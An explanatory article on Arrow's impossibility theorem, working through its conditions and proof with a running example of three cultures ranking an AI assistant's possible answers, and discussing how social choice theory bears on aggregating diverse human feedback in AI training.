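# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the aggregation of cultural values in AI systems

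## Combining rankings: voters, options and cultures

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' separate preferences or judgements into one collective decision. The American economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1951. The theorem concerns rules that combine people's rankings of some options into one ranking for the whole group. It shows that with three or more options, no such rule can meet all of a short list of conditions, each of which looks mild on its own.

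AI researchers have recently taken an interest in the theorem. Companies that build AI systems ask people how a system should behave, and someone then has to combine their conflicting answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use methods from social choice theory, which has dealt with this kind of problem since the eighteenth century, instead of improvising. Some writers go further and treat whole cultures, rather than individuals, as Arrow's voters.

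### Rankings, profiles and rules

A ranking orders the options from better to worse. It must be complete, meaning that for any two options the voter either prefers one or ranks them equal. It must also be transitive, meaning that a voter who puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. Three options allow 13 rankings, six without ties and seven with ties. A ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is, so a voter who finds x excellent and y terrible may submit the same ranking as one who only slightly prefers x. Arrow chose this restriction deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's, and so no use for information about the strength of preferences.

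A profile is a list of rankings, one for each voter. Three voters and three options give 13 × 13 × 13, or 2,197, possible profiles.

A social welfare function is a rule that turns every profile it accepts into one group ranking. It must cover every such profile because Arrow was looking for a rule that people could adopt before anyone knew how the voters would rank the options. The group ranking must be complete and transitive, like the voters' rankings, a requirement that social choice theorists call social ordering. These conditions don't make the rule fair. For example, a social welfare function can always copy voter 1's ranking, or always rank x above y above z, whatever the voters think.

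### Three cultures and one question

Suppose that a person writes to an AI assistant about a job offer abroad. Taking it would mean leaving ageing parents behind. The assistant could answer in three ways:

- A: it urges the person to move.
- B: it urges the person to stay.
- C: it gives no advice.

Three cultures rank these answers. Culture 1 values independence and expects an adviser to commit to a view, so it ranks A over B over C. Culture 2 puts duty to parents first and would rather the assistant stay quiet than encourage someone to leave, so it ranks B over C over A. People in culture 3 think a machine should not steer family decisions, but that if it must, it should side with the person's own ambitions, so they rank C over A over B.

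These cultures are fictional, and treating each as a single voter with a single ranking simplifies considerably, but their disagreement about parents has a counterpart in survey data. *Attitudes Towards Filial Responsibility in 11 European Countries* (Kääriäinen, Tanskanen and Danielsbacka, 2024) cites earlier research showing that belief in adult children's duty to care for their parents is generally strongest in Mediterranean and Eastern Europe and weakest in the Nordic countries. In the paper's own data, the belief weakened between 2001 and 2017 in every country studied except Great Britain. In the European Values Study, a large recurring survey, 93% of respondents in Georgia and 87% in Croatia agreed that children have a duty to provide long-term care, according to Croatia Week's *Croatian perspective vs European norms for elderly care*. Opinion also differs within countries. *You will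 take care of me when I am old* (Hess, Schmitz and colleagues) found that women supported the norm less than men did, and that this gap was wider where more women had paid work.

### Majority voting and the cycle

The obvious way to combine the three rankings is pairwise majority voting, which compares the answers two at a time and ranks the one more voters prefer above the other.

- A against B: cultures 1 and 3 prefer A, so A wins by two to one.
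- B against C: cultures 1 and 2 prefer B, so B wins by two to one.
- C against A: cultures 2 and 3 prefer C, so C wins by two to one.

The group therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Each culture's own ranking is coherent, and the cycle appears only when majority voting combines the rankings. Majority voting has no ranking to enter in this row of the long table, so it fails social ordering.

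Whichever answer the developer has the assistant give, two of the three cultures prefer the same alternative. If the assistant urges the move, cultures 2 and 3 both prefer silence. If it keeps silent, cultures 1 and 2 both prefer that it urge the person to stay. Voting on two options at a time, with each winner facing the remaining option, produces a final winner, but that winner depends on the order of the votes. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, while A wins if it is between B and C.

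Three voters ranking three options without ties can produce 216 profiles, of which 12, or just under 6%, contain a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that this share grows with the number of voters and options if every profile is equally likely, but that it can be much lower if preferences depart even slightly but systematically from that assumption. Real preferences have plenty of patterns, so a developer who consults several cultures has no particular reason to expect a cycle on any given question, but can't rule one out.

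### The Borda count and the tie

Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda favoured a points system, the Borda count. It gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and ranks the options by their totals. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one, and a last place none.

| Culture | Ranking, best to worst | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
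|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three answers tie under the Borda count. A three-way tie is a complete and transitive group ranking, so the Borda count succeeds here where majority voting failed. But the developer still has no single answer to give, and has to break the tie with something other than the three rankings, such as a coin flip, a preset default or the developer's own taste.

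The method is used on AI systems, though not always under Borda's name. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked 982 people to rank three answers to each of a set of contested prompts. They then combined the rankings for each prompt by averaging each answer's position. If everyone ranks all three answers, this gives the same order as the Borda count, because each step up in position is worth one point. In the example of the three cultures, every answer has an average position of second.

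That tie occurs because the example is symmetrical, with each answer ranked first once, second once and last once. When the rankings are less symmetrical, reasonable rules can produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters: four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The majorities again form a cycle (12 to 11 for A over B, 13 to 10 for B over C, 15 to 8 for C over A). The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again, eliminates C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, the one for A over B, so B wins. If these 23 people were ranking the answers about moving abroad, the assistant could urge the move, urge the person to stay, or give no advice, depending only on the counting rule.

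### Why one model forces the question

If each culture had its own assistant, each could have its favourite answer and there would be no need to combine their rankings. A single model that serves all three has to respond to the message somehow. Declining to advise is not neutral, because it is option C, culture 3's first choice. Developers can let users adjust a model's behaviour, as OpenAI does, but many people will use the default. In *Collective alignment* (2025), an account of a survey on how its models should behave, OpenAI calls such defaults powerful and accepts that on some divisions between cultures "no single default will satisfy everyone".

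There is evidence that existing defaults already favour some values over others. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed everyday prompts to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and had them choose among answers written to express different values, such as religious and traditional values or secular ones. Choices varied widely within each of the five countries. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers almost always expressed secular values and individual self-expression, a range that included only 41% of the human participants. The models' answers covered a somewhat wider range in other languages, especially Hindi.

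### What the votes and the options are

Cultures don't vote on how an AI assistant should behave, so anyone who wants to aggregate their values needs a substitute for votes. There are three main possibilities.

Survey answers are the easiest to get. The World Values Survey, for instance, asks people whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, and *Family policy from a global perspective* reports that they answer on a five-point scale. These data cover many countries, but they don't show what people want chatbots to say about the duty. A person may firmly believe in it and still not want a chatbot to weigh in, so somebody has to convert the survey answer into a ranking of A, B and C, and others could dispute that conversion.

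Annotators' comparisons are more relevant, because people judge the model's answers directly. Preference training uses these comparisons, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a language model trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and annotators say which they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score meant to predict how well people would like it. Finally, the language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the earlier version. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers in practice repeat these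 steps many times and sometimes have another AI model do the judging. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

Preference training, like an election, combines people's preferences. If annotators from the three cultures compare the three answers, each answer ends up with one score. Three scores can only rank the answers or tie them, so they cannot reproduce the cycle. Conitzer and colleagues regard this pooling of diverse annotators' preferences as an implicit form of aggregation that is opaque or flawed. They also point out that developers have often recruited annotators through online labour platforms, a choice that affects whose preferences are counted.

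Written principles are the remaining candidate. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) collected principles from members of the public and trained a language model to follow them. People's principles conflict just as their rankings do. When Hitzig and colleagues gathered criteria for a good answer to a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for relevant Islamic context.

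Someone has to decide what people vote on, too. The options may be particular answers to a particular prompt, as in the running example, or general policies, such as advising on family matters only when the user asks for an opinion. They may also be written rules like those in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes how OpenAI uses that document to guide training and evaluation. Conitzer and colleagues add that people could vote on mixtures, so that the assistant might give A on some occasions and C on others. A vote on a rule settles thousands of answers at once, but voters may interpret the same rule quite differently. In OpenAI's survey, about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt, and the company used their rankings and reasons to draft changes to its written rules. OpenAI concedes that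 its method of turning votes on answers into rules is inexact. All the participants also had to be able to read English, which must have excluded more people from some cultures than from others.

Which options the voters are given also matters. The usual way to prepare a comparison is to draw several answers to a prompt from the same model. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values. Members of culture 2 would not find B in most such sets. Explicitly asking the model for four answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

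Choices of this kind arise throughout the development of an AI system. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) traces them from the decision to build a system at all, through selecting and labelling data, to setting the training objective. People may have conflicting preferences at each of these points, and according to the paper, developers usually combine them implicitly or not at all.

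## Arrow's theorem and its proof

Majority voting and the Borda count both had problems with the three cultures, but a better rule might still exist. Condorcet, Borda and their successors looked for one by studying how particular rules behaved. Arrow instead started from properties that people might want a rule to have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He asked which rules have them, and found that no rule has all the properties on his list.

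### The exact statement

Suppose that there are three or more options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Arrow's theorem is that no rule for combining the voters' rankings meets all five of these conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every logically possible profile.
2. Social ordering: the group ranking is always complete and transitive.
3. Pareto efficiency: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
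4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank x against y.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences become the group's in every profile.

Both minimum numbers are necessary. Two options can't form a cycle, so with only two, majority voting meets every condition. It is arguably also the best rule in that case. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) presents a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. With two options and an odd number of voters, none of them indifferent, majority voting is the only rule that always picks a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never makes a winner lose because it has gained support. Arrow's theorem requires at least two voters because Pareto efficiency alone makes a sole voter a dictator.

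Arrow built social ordering into his definition of a social welfare function. Many authors now list it as a separate condition, which makes it easier to ask what happens without it.

### The case for each condition

Arrow called his conditions value judgements and accepted that people could question them.

An unrestricted domain makes sense if people adopt the rule before they know anything about the voters' preferences. A developer who used majority voting but set aside every question on which it produced a cycle would violate this condition, because the rule would have no result for the three cultures. The condition applies to preferences over a fixed set of options, so it doesn't require a rule to handle new options. It is unreasonable in some settings. If people are dividing a pie, and everybody knows that each person cares only about the size of their own slice, a rule doesn't need to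 cover profiles in which somebody wants a smaller one.

Arrow first defended the social ordering condition by arguing that a group's choices should be rational in the way a person's are. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this transfers a property of individuals to groups. In the second edition of his book, Arrow argued instead that transitivity makes the final choice independent of the path the group takes to it. Majority voting violates the condition in the running example, where the winner depended on which pair of answers was voted on first.

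Relaxing social ordering slightly, by requiring strict preferences to be transitive but not ties, doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that, with Arrow's other requirements in place, the only rules this allows are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the group adopts any strict preference that all the oligarchs share, and any oligarch who prefers one option to another can stop the group from ranking them the other way round. Suppose cultures 1 (ABC) and 3 (CAB) are the oligarchs. They both prefer A to B, so the group ranks A above B. They disagree about C against A and C against B, so the group ranks C level with each. A is then above B although both are level with C, and culture 2's ranking has made no difference.

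Arrow thought nobody could dispute Pareto efficiency except perhaps on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". A developer would violate it by fixing the ranking C, A, B in advance and keeping it even if all three cultures came to prefer A to C. The condition applies only when every voter strictly prefers the same one of two options. If cultures 1 and 2 prefer A to C and culture 3 is indifferent between A and C, the condition allows any group ranking of the two.

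Independence is harder to grasp because it compares two profiles. In the running example, the Borda count gave each answer three points. Now suppose that culture 3 becomes less keen on silence and moves C from first place to second, changing its ranking from CAB to ACB. Cultures 1 and 3 still prefer A to B, and culture 2 still prefers B to A. But A now has four points and B has three, so the Borda count violates independence by ranking A above B instead of tying them. Majority voting always satisfies independence because it ranks A and B only by counting how many cultures prefer each one to the other.

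Arrow argued for independence by imagining an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have submitted their rankings. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, he wrote that the officials should surely cross out the dead candidate's name and use the rankings that remain. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. His example used a points system, with four points for first place, three for second and so on. Two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y, so x beats z by ten points to eight. If y drops out, x and z tie, even though every voter had ranked y below x.

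This example doesn't quite fit the condition. When a candidate dies, an option disappears and the voters' preferences stay the same, whereas independence concerns a case in which the options stay the same and some preferences change. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, though other theorists have disagreed. Arrow later added a second argument, that nobody can observe people's preferences about options that aren't available. But independence also excludes preferences about available options. When the group ranks A against B, it must ignore where the cultures rank C, even if C is available and their rankings of it are known.

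Non-dictatorship is the easiest condition to defend, since a rule that always copies culture 1's ranking hardly combines anything. But Arrow's definition of a dictator covers only the dictator's strict preferences, so if culture 1 were the dictator and were indifferent between A and B, the other cultures could still determine how the rule ranks them.

### The proof: power over one pair spreads to every pair

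The usual proof takes a rule that meets the first four conditions and shows that the rule must have a dictator by tracking which groups of voters can determine the outcome.

A group is decisive for x over y if the result ranks x above y whenever all the group's members strictly prefer x to y, whatever the other voters prefer. A group overrules the rest on x over y if the result ranks x above y whenever all its members prefer x to y and all the other voters prefer y to x. Overruling the rest is the weaker power, because it covers only the case of total opposition. It is also easy to detect, because independence implies that a group that wins against total opposition in one profile wins in every profile where the voters divide over x and y in the same way.

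Suppose that a group G overrules the rest on A over B. It is then decisive for A over C as well. To see why, take any profile in which all of G's members prefer A to C, while the other voters rank A and C however they like. By independence, moving B around in the voters' rankings can't affect the group's ranking of A against C. So put B between A and C in the ranking of each member of G, and at the top of everyone else's ranking. If G is culture 1 alone, for instance, the new rankings might be ABC for culture 1, BCA for culture 2 and BAC for culture 3. Three things follow:

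- The result ranks A above B, because G's members prefer A to B, everyone else prefers B to A, and G overrules the rest on this pair.
- The result ranks B above C by Pareto efficiency, because every voter now prefers B to C.
- The result therefore ranks A above C, by transitivity.

Nobody's ranking of A against C has changed, so the result must also rank A above C in the original profile. We assumed only that G could get A ranked above B when everyone outside G preferred B to A. It follows that G can get A ranked above C whatever the others prefer.

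A similar argument replaces the first option in the pair instead of the second. In any profile where G's members prefer C to B, we can put A between C and B in the members' rankings and at the bottom of everyone else's. Every voter then prefers C to A, so society ranks C above A. G secures A over B as before, so society ranks C above B. G is therefore decisive for C over B.

These two moves are enough to reach every pair. From A over B, G gains A over C and C over B. From A over C, it gains B over C and, in the stronger sense, A over B. From C over B, it gains C over A, and from B over C, it gains B over A. With more than three options, replacing one option at a time reaches any other pair. Grossi calls this step the contagion lemma.

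### A decisive group contains a smaller one

The second step splits a decisive group with at least two members into two parts. It uses the profile from the running example, in which cultures 1, 2 and 3 rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, respectively. Let cultures 1 and 2 together be decisive, with culture 3 outside the group.

Cultures 1 and 2 both prefer B to C, so the result must rank B above C. A has to go somewhere in that ranking, and there are two cases:

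- The result ranks A above C. Only culture 1 prefers A to C, while cultures 2 and 3 both prefer C to A. Culture 1 has therefore overruled the rest on this pair, and by the first step it is decisive on every pair.
- The result does not rank A above C. C is then above A or level with it, and since B is above C, B must be above A. Only culture 2 prefers B to A. Culture 2 has therefore overruled the rest, and is decisive on every pair.

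Either way, one of the two cultures is decisive without the other. The same argument works for larger groups. A thousand voters with the ranking ABC can replace culture 1, and another thousand with BCA can replace culture 2. The argument also works if nobody is outside the group.

Majority voting failed on this profile, and the proof shows why. Under it, any two of the cultures can outvote the third, so no culture can win alone. But once cultures 1 and 2 have put B above C, any position for A in the collective ranking lets one culture prevail against the other two.

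### From the whole electorate to one voter

Pareto efficiency makes the group of all voters decisive. By the second step, any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating the step eventually leaves one person. If each split is as even as possible, an electorate of 1,000 shrinks to one person in at most ten steps. That person is decisive on every pair and is therefore a dictator. A rule that meets the first four conditions must therefore break the fifth, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't show who the dictator is, because that depends on the rule.

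Grossi finishes the proof slightly differently, by showing that if two groups are decisive, the voters who belong to both must also form a decisive group. Majority voting lacks this property. Cultures 1 and 2 can outvote culture 3, and cultures 2 and 3 can outvote culture 1, but culture 2, the only member of both pairs, can't outvote the other two by itself.

The proof needs a finite number of voters because otherwise the splitting might never end. Peter Fishburn showed that the other conditions don't force a dictator if there are infinitely many voters, a result that Livson and Prokopenko (2025) discuss in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*. This exception doesn't help anyone combining the values of actual people or cultures, since there are only finitely many of them.

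### Equal treatment of the options as a by-product

None of the five conditions requires a rule to treat the options equally. Independence applies to each pair of options separately, so it allows different standards for different pairs. For example, a developer might require all the cultures to agree before the assistant ranks urging the move above urging the person to stay, because leaving one's parents is hard to undo, but let a simple majority settle every other comparison. Neither independence nor Pareto efficiency alone forbids this.

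Together they do rule it out, if the rule also has an unrestricted domain and always produces a proper ranking. The first step of the proof showed that a group that overrules the rest on one pair does so on every pair. If cultures 1 and 2 can impose B over C on culture 3, they can also impose A over B, or B over A. So when voters divide the same way on two pairs of options, the rule must rank both pairs the same way. Theorists call this strong neutrality.

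The argument still has one gap, because a rule might tie two options that voters disagree about. Grossi shows that this can't happen when every voter has strict preferences. Suppose that some voters prefer A to B, the rest prefer B to A, and the rule ties A and B. Now consider two ways of placing C in the voters' rankings.

| | Voters who prefer A to B | Voters who prefer B to A | Unanimous preference | Result |
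|---|---|---|---|---|
| First placing of C | A, C, B | C, B, A | C over B | C above B, which is level with A, so C above A |
| Second placing of C | A, B, C | B, C, A | B over C | A level with B, which is above C, so A above C |

In both rows the first set of voters prefers A to C and the second prefers C to A. Independence therefore requires the same collective ranking of A and C in both rows, but the rankings are opposite, so the original tie is impossible. The Borda count could produce a three-way tie among the cultures' answers only because it violates independence.

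The result holds only for strict preferences. For example, a rule could copy culture 1's ranking and, wherever culture 1 is indifferent, put C above A and A above B. This rule meets the first four conditions but is not neutral, because it favours C when culture 1 is indifferent. Neutrality therefore follows from Arrow's premises where preferences are strict, but is not itself a premise. Replacing independence with strong neutrality would still give a valid theorem, but a weaker one, because strong neutrality is more demanding and fewer rules satisfy it.

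### From the article of 1950 to the edition of 1963

Arrow did this work as a graduate student. He published a short account in 1950, in the article that contains the example of the dead candidate, and the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951. He called his result a "possibility theorem", and his conditions differed from the modern ones. He asked only that the rule accept a sufficiently wide range of profiles, and he had two conditions in place of Pareto efficiency. One required that an option ahead of another stay ahead if it rises or stays in place in each person's ranking and nothing else changes. The other, which he called citizens' sovereignty, was that the rule must not fix the ranking of any two options in advance.

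Together with independence, these two conditions imply Pareto efficiency. By citizens' sovereignty, the group ranks x above y in some profile. If x then moves to the top of every voter's ranking, monotonicity keeps x above y in the group ranking. Everyone now prefers x to y. By independence, the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how voters rank those two, so the group ranks x above y whenever every voter does.

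For simplicity, the proof in the article covered only two voters and three options. Arrow first worked through the six ordered pairs of options to show that if either voter could overrule the other on a single pair, that voter would be a dictator. Without a dictator, two voters who disagree about a pair must therefore produce a tie. If one voter ranks the options ABC and the other ranks them CAB, both prefer A to B, so A is above B in the group ranking. They disagree about B and C, so those two are tied, which puts A above C. But they also disagree about A and C, so A and C must be tied. This contradiction proves the theorem for two voters.

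In 1957 Julian Blau found a mistake in Arrow's theorem, which he called "false in general" (quoted in Eichinger's 2009 lecture slides, *"A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare" (1950)*). The mistake lay in the loose condition on the domain, which Blau took to mean that voters must be free to rank some three options in every possible way. He then built a rule that satisfied all of Arrow's conditions. It has four options, A, B, C and D, and at least three voters, one of whom he named Glutton. Each voter must rank D either first or last but may order A, B and C freely, and everyone else must put D at the opposite end from Glutton. The rule copies Glutton's ranking of A, B and C and puts D where the other voters put it.

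Glutton controls the order of A, B and C but is always overruled on D, and so is not a dictator. The first step of the modern proof fails here. Extending Glutton's power from A over B to A over D requires a profile in which every voter prefers B to D, and Blau's restrictions exclude every such profile because Glutton and the others always disagree about D. Blau repaired the theorem by requiring the rule to accept every possible profile.

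Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted the criticism of Arrow's theorem but objected that Blau's version rested on far stronger assumptions than Arrow's and so lost much of its practical significance. The objection has some merit, because the theorem does not need an unrestricted domain. The proof by decisive groups uses at most three options at a time, so it works as long as voters can rank every set of three options in every possible way, even if some rankings of the full list never occur.

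Arrow restated his conditions in the second edition of the book, in 1963. He adopted the unrestricted domain and replaced the two older conditions with Pareto efficiency, which also simplified the proof. The five conditions used today derive from that edition.

### Why the theorem needs all five conditions

All five conditions are necessary for the impossibility, because for each one there is a rule that violates it and satisfies the other four.

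| Condition broken | Rule | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting among an odd number of voters, restricted to single-peaked profiles | It has no result for any other profile |
| Social ordering | Majority voting on every profile | The three cultures' rankings produce a cycle |
| Pareto efficiency | Always rank C above A above B | C stays above A even if every culture prefers A |
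| Independence | Borda count | A change in C's position alters the ranking of A against B |
| Non-dictatorship | Always copy culture 1's ranking | Culture 1 prevails even if both other cultures disagree |

In a single-peaked profile, the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less and less on either side of a favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting on such a profile always yields a proper ranking if the number of voters is odd. Majority voting also has no dictator, as long as each voter is outvoted in at least one permitted profile.

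The Borda count passes the other four tests. It can add up the points for any profile, and ranking options by their totals can't create a cycle. Anyone who prefers x to y gives x more points than y, so if every voter prefers x, x gets a higher total. No voter is a dictator, because the others can give another option enough points to overtake that voter's favourite.

The fixed ranking satisfies four of Arrow's five conditions. It accepts every profile and always gives a complete and transitive result. Because the result doesn't depend on the voters' preferences, irrelevant preferences can't change it and no voter is a dictator. The ranking fails Pareto efficiency, the only condition that requires a rule to take voters' preferences into account.

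The theorem implies that every rule that meets the other four conditions, like majority voting, must produce an intransitive result for some profile. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved a stronger result in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. They showed that every such rule produces, for at least one profile, a cycle that runs through all the options, however many there are, though some neighbouring options in the cycle may be tied. A cycle among three of ten options might still leave a fourth that beats all the others, but a cycle through all ten leaves no first or last place.

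### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all five conditions, but it doesn't measure how often a rule fails or how much the failure matters. The fixed ranking and the Borda count each break one condition, yet few people would call them equally bad, because the fixed ranking ignores every voter while the Borda count uses everyone's full ranking. Someone choosing between rules has to decide which condition to give up, and the theorem doesn't help with that decision.

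The theorem also does not imply that problems arise in every profile. Arrow noted in his 1950 article that the paradox of majority voting "need not occur", and with three voters and three options, only a small share of possible profiles produce a cycle.

Independence and non-dictatorship concern how a rule behaves across many profiles, so neither can be breached in a single profile. In the running example, there is no pair of answers on which all three cultures agree, so each of the 13 possible rankings of A, B and C is compatible with Pareto efficiency. Only three of them match a culture's own ranking. A developer who faced only this profile could adopt any of the other ten without ignoring a unanimous preference or siding with one culture on every pair. The conflict appears only when the developer wants a rule that covers all the profiles that might come up and gives consistent results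 from one profile to the next.

The economist Ian Little rejected that demand for consistency in 1952. He argued that if people's tastes change, the group may need a new ranking, but the new ranking doesn't have to be related to the old one in any particular way. On this view independence has no justification, and without it the theorem doesn't apply. The objection is less persuasive for a developer than for a philosopher judging the welfare of a whole society, because a developer has thousands of questions to settle and needs a procedure for them all, since working out each ranking by hand isn't feasible.

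The theorem does not imply that any actual procedure has a dictator. A dictator is unavoidable only if a rule meets the other four conditions, and familiar methods such as majority voting and the Borda count don't meet all four. A dictator in Arrow's sense may also have no power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever is sitting closest. Zelig joins a committee of three that decides by majority vote. He and his neighbour always agree, so they always outvote the third member. Every strict preference that Zelig holds therefore becomes the committee's, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition.

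Zelig's case depends on a restricted domain, since he never disagrees with both of his colleagues. With an unrestricted domain, there are profiles in which everyone else opposes the dictator and the dictator still wins, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "dictator". So even if an AI model's answers match one culture's ranking on hundreds of questions, that does not show that the culture is a dictator in Arrow's sense. The match would have to persist however all the cultures' rankings changed.

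## How the theorem has been carried over from people to cultures

Arrow's proof uses only the voters' rankings, so it would also work for committees, firms or cultures, provided that each had a complete and transitive ranking of the same options. To carry the theorem over to cultures and AI systems, a writer mainly has to specify what replaces each of Arrow's terms.

| In Arrow's theorem | With cultures and an AI system | In the running example |
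|---|---|---|
| Voter | A culture with one complete, transitive ranking | Cultures 1, 2 and 3 |
| Option | A way the system could behave | The answers A, B and C |
| Profile | The list of all the cultures' rankings | ABC, BCA, CAB |
| Social welfare function | Training, or the writing of rules for the system | Preference training on comparisons from the three cultures |
| Group ranking | The order of preference the system ends up with | The reward model's scores for A, B and C |
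| Dictator | A culture whose strict preferences the system follows whatever the others prefer | Culture 1, if A beats B whenever culture 1 prefers it, and likewise for every other pair |

Arrow meant the rankings in his theorem to express values, which are also what cultures differ over, so the theorem isn't limited to matters of taste. In his book he distinguished a person's tastes, which rank outcomes by what that person gets out of them, from the person's values, which also include general standards of fairness. A view about what a chatbot should tell strangers about their parents fits this description of values well.

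*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) gives a practical reason for using cultures rather than individual people. A single target for the whole world hides systematic differences between populations, while fitting a model to each person takes a lot of data about that person and works poorly for new users. Cultural communities lie in between. This is a good reason for a developer to collect data by culture, but it doesn't show that a culture has one ranking, which the theorem requires and many people would doubt.

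In the table, the social welfare function can be a process of writing rules. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) proposes permanent citizens' assemblies, drawn by lot with guaranteed places for cultural communities, that would issue binding mandates for AI systems. Sahoo declines to prescribe a single method of aggregation because that would recreate, in the procedure itself, the monoculture that the assemblies are meant to prevent. Mandates that bind every community would need a supermajority. Where communities disagree, each could have its own mandate and opt out of the wider ones. If the three cultures used a three-quarters threshold, they would settle none of the comparisons between A, B and C, because each divides them two to one. This would avoid the cycle, but the developer would have no instruction to follow.

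The translation is looser for the output. A deployed model gives an answer, not a ranking, so Bachmann and colleagues model a system's behaviour as a social choice function, which selects options without having to rank the rest. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that every social welfare function also provides such a choice, the option it ranks first. The reverse isn't true, so Arrow's theorem doesn't automatically cover rules that only pick a winner. *Jackpot!* also limits the theorem to deterministic rules. That matters because a language model normally draws its answers at random from a range of possibilities, so it might urge the move on one occasion and not mention it on the next.

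### Which conditions are supposed to clash

The Borda count satisfies Pareto efficiency, non-dictatorship and neutrality, although people sometimes name these three as the conditions that no AI system can satisfy among cultures. A published paper that argues for this trio is hard to find. Grossi and *Jackpot!* both give the usual trio, which has independence instead of neutrality, and treat Arrow's other two conditions as part of the definition of a rule. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) presents neutrality as a consequence of independence and unanimity when no voter is indifferent, as in the proof above.

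The closest published result, which does not concern AI, is in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026). The paper proves that with three or more options, no social welfare function jointly satisfies weak Pareto efficiency, anonymity, neutrality and representative consistency, a condition on voters grouped under representatives. One step of the proof uses the same pattern of rankings as the running example, ABC, BCA and CAB. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A turns these rankings into one another, so a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must tie A, B and C. This tie leads to a contradiction only when representative consistency is also required.

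### Mishra's vote among annotators

Early writers on value alignment mentioned Arrow mostly in passing. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) predicted that AI systems would escape his theorem, arguing that it depends on two constraints that may not apply to them: that different people's preferences can't be compared, and that voters need an incentive to be honest. Arrow's framework does rule out comparing people's preferences, but the constraint about honesty comes from a later theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discussed social choice as one of several approaches to alignment, and expressed doubt that it could settle whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them.

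Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, credits Gabriel with touching on the impossibility theorems and applies them to RLHF. The voters are the annotators, whom Mishra calls reinforcers, and the options are stretches of conversation between a person and the model. Each annotator has a private reward function that assigns a number to every step of a conversation, and prefers the conversation with the higher total. Each annotator's ranking is therefore complete and transitive. If the options are single answers to one prompt, reward functions can produce any such ranking. An aggregation rule then turns the annotators' rankings into a collective one.

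Mishra asks whether a developer could combine annotators' preferences democratically even if the annotators perfectly represented the people who use the models. Others had complained that they don't, and Mishra mentions that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals.

To show that the choice of rule matters, Mishra gives an example in which 30% of annotators rank three conversations ABC, 45% rank them BCA and 25% rank them CAB. These are the three cultures' rankings again, with unequal weights. According to Mishra, plurality voting, which counts only first places, selects A, and a majority rule based on the full rankings selects B. In fact, B wins under plurality with 45%, while A wins under instant runoff, beating B by 55% to 45% after C is eliminated. Pairwise majority voting gives a cycle, with 55% preferring A to B, 75% preferring B to C and 70% preferring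 C to A. Mishra's point still holds despite the error, since different rules do give different results.

Mishra then states Arrow's theorem. The list of axioms omits unrestricted domain, but the set-up allows every ranking, which is the same condition. The application is mathematically sound, because combining annotators' full rankings with a rule is the problem Arrow's theorem addresses.

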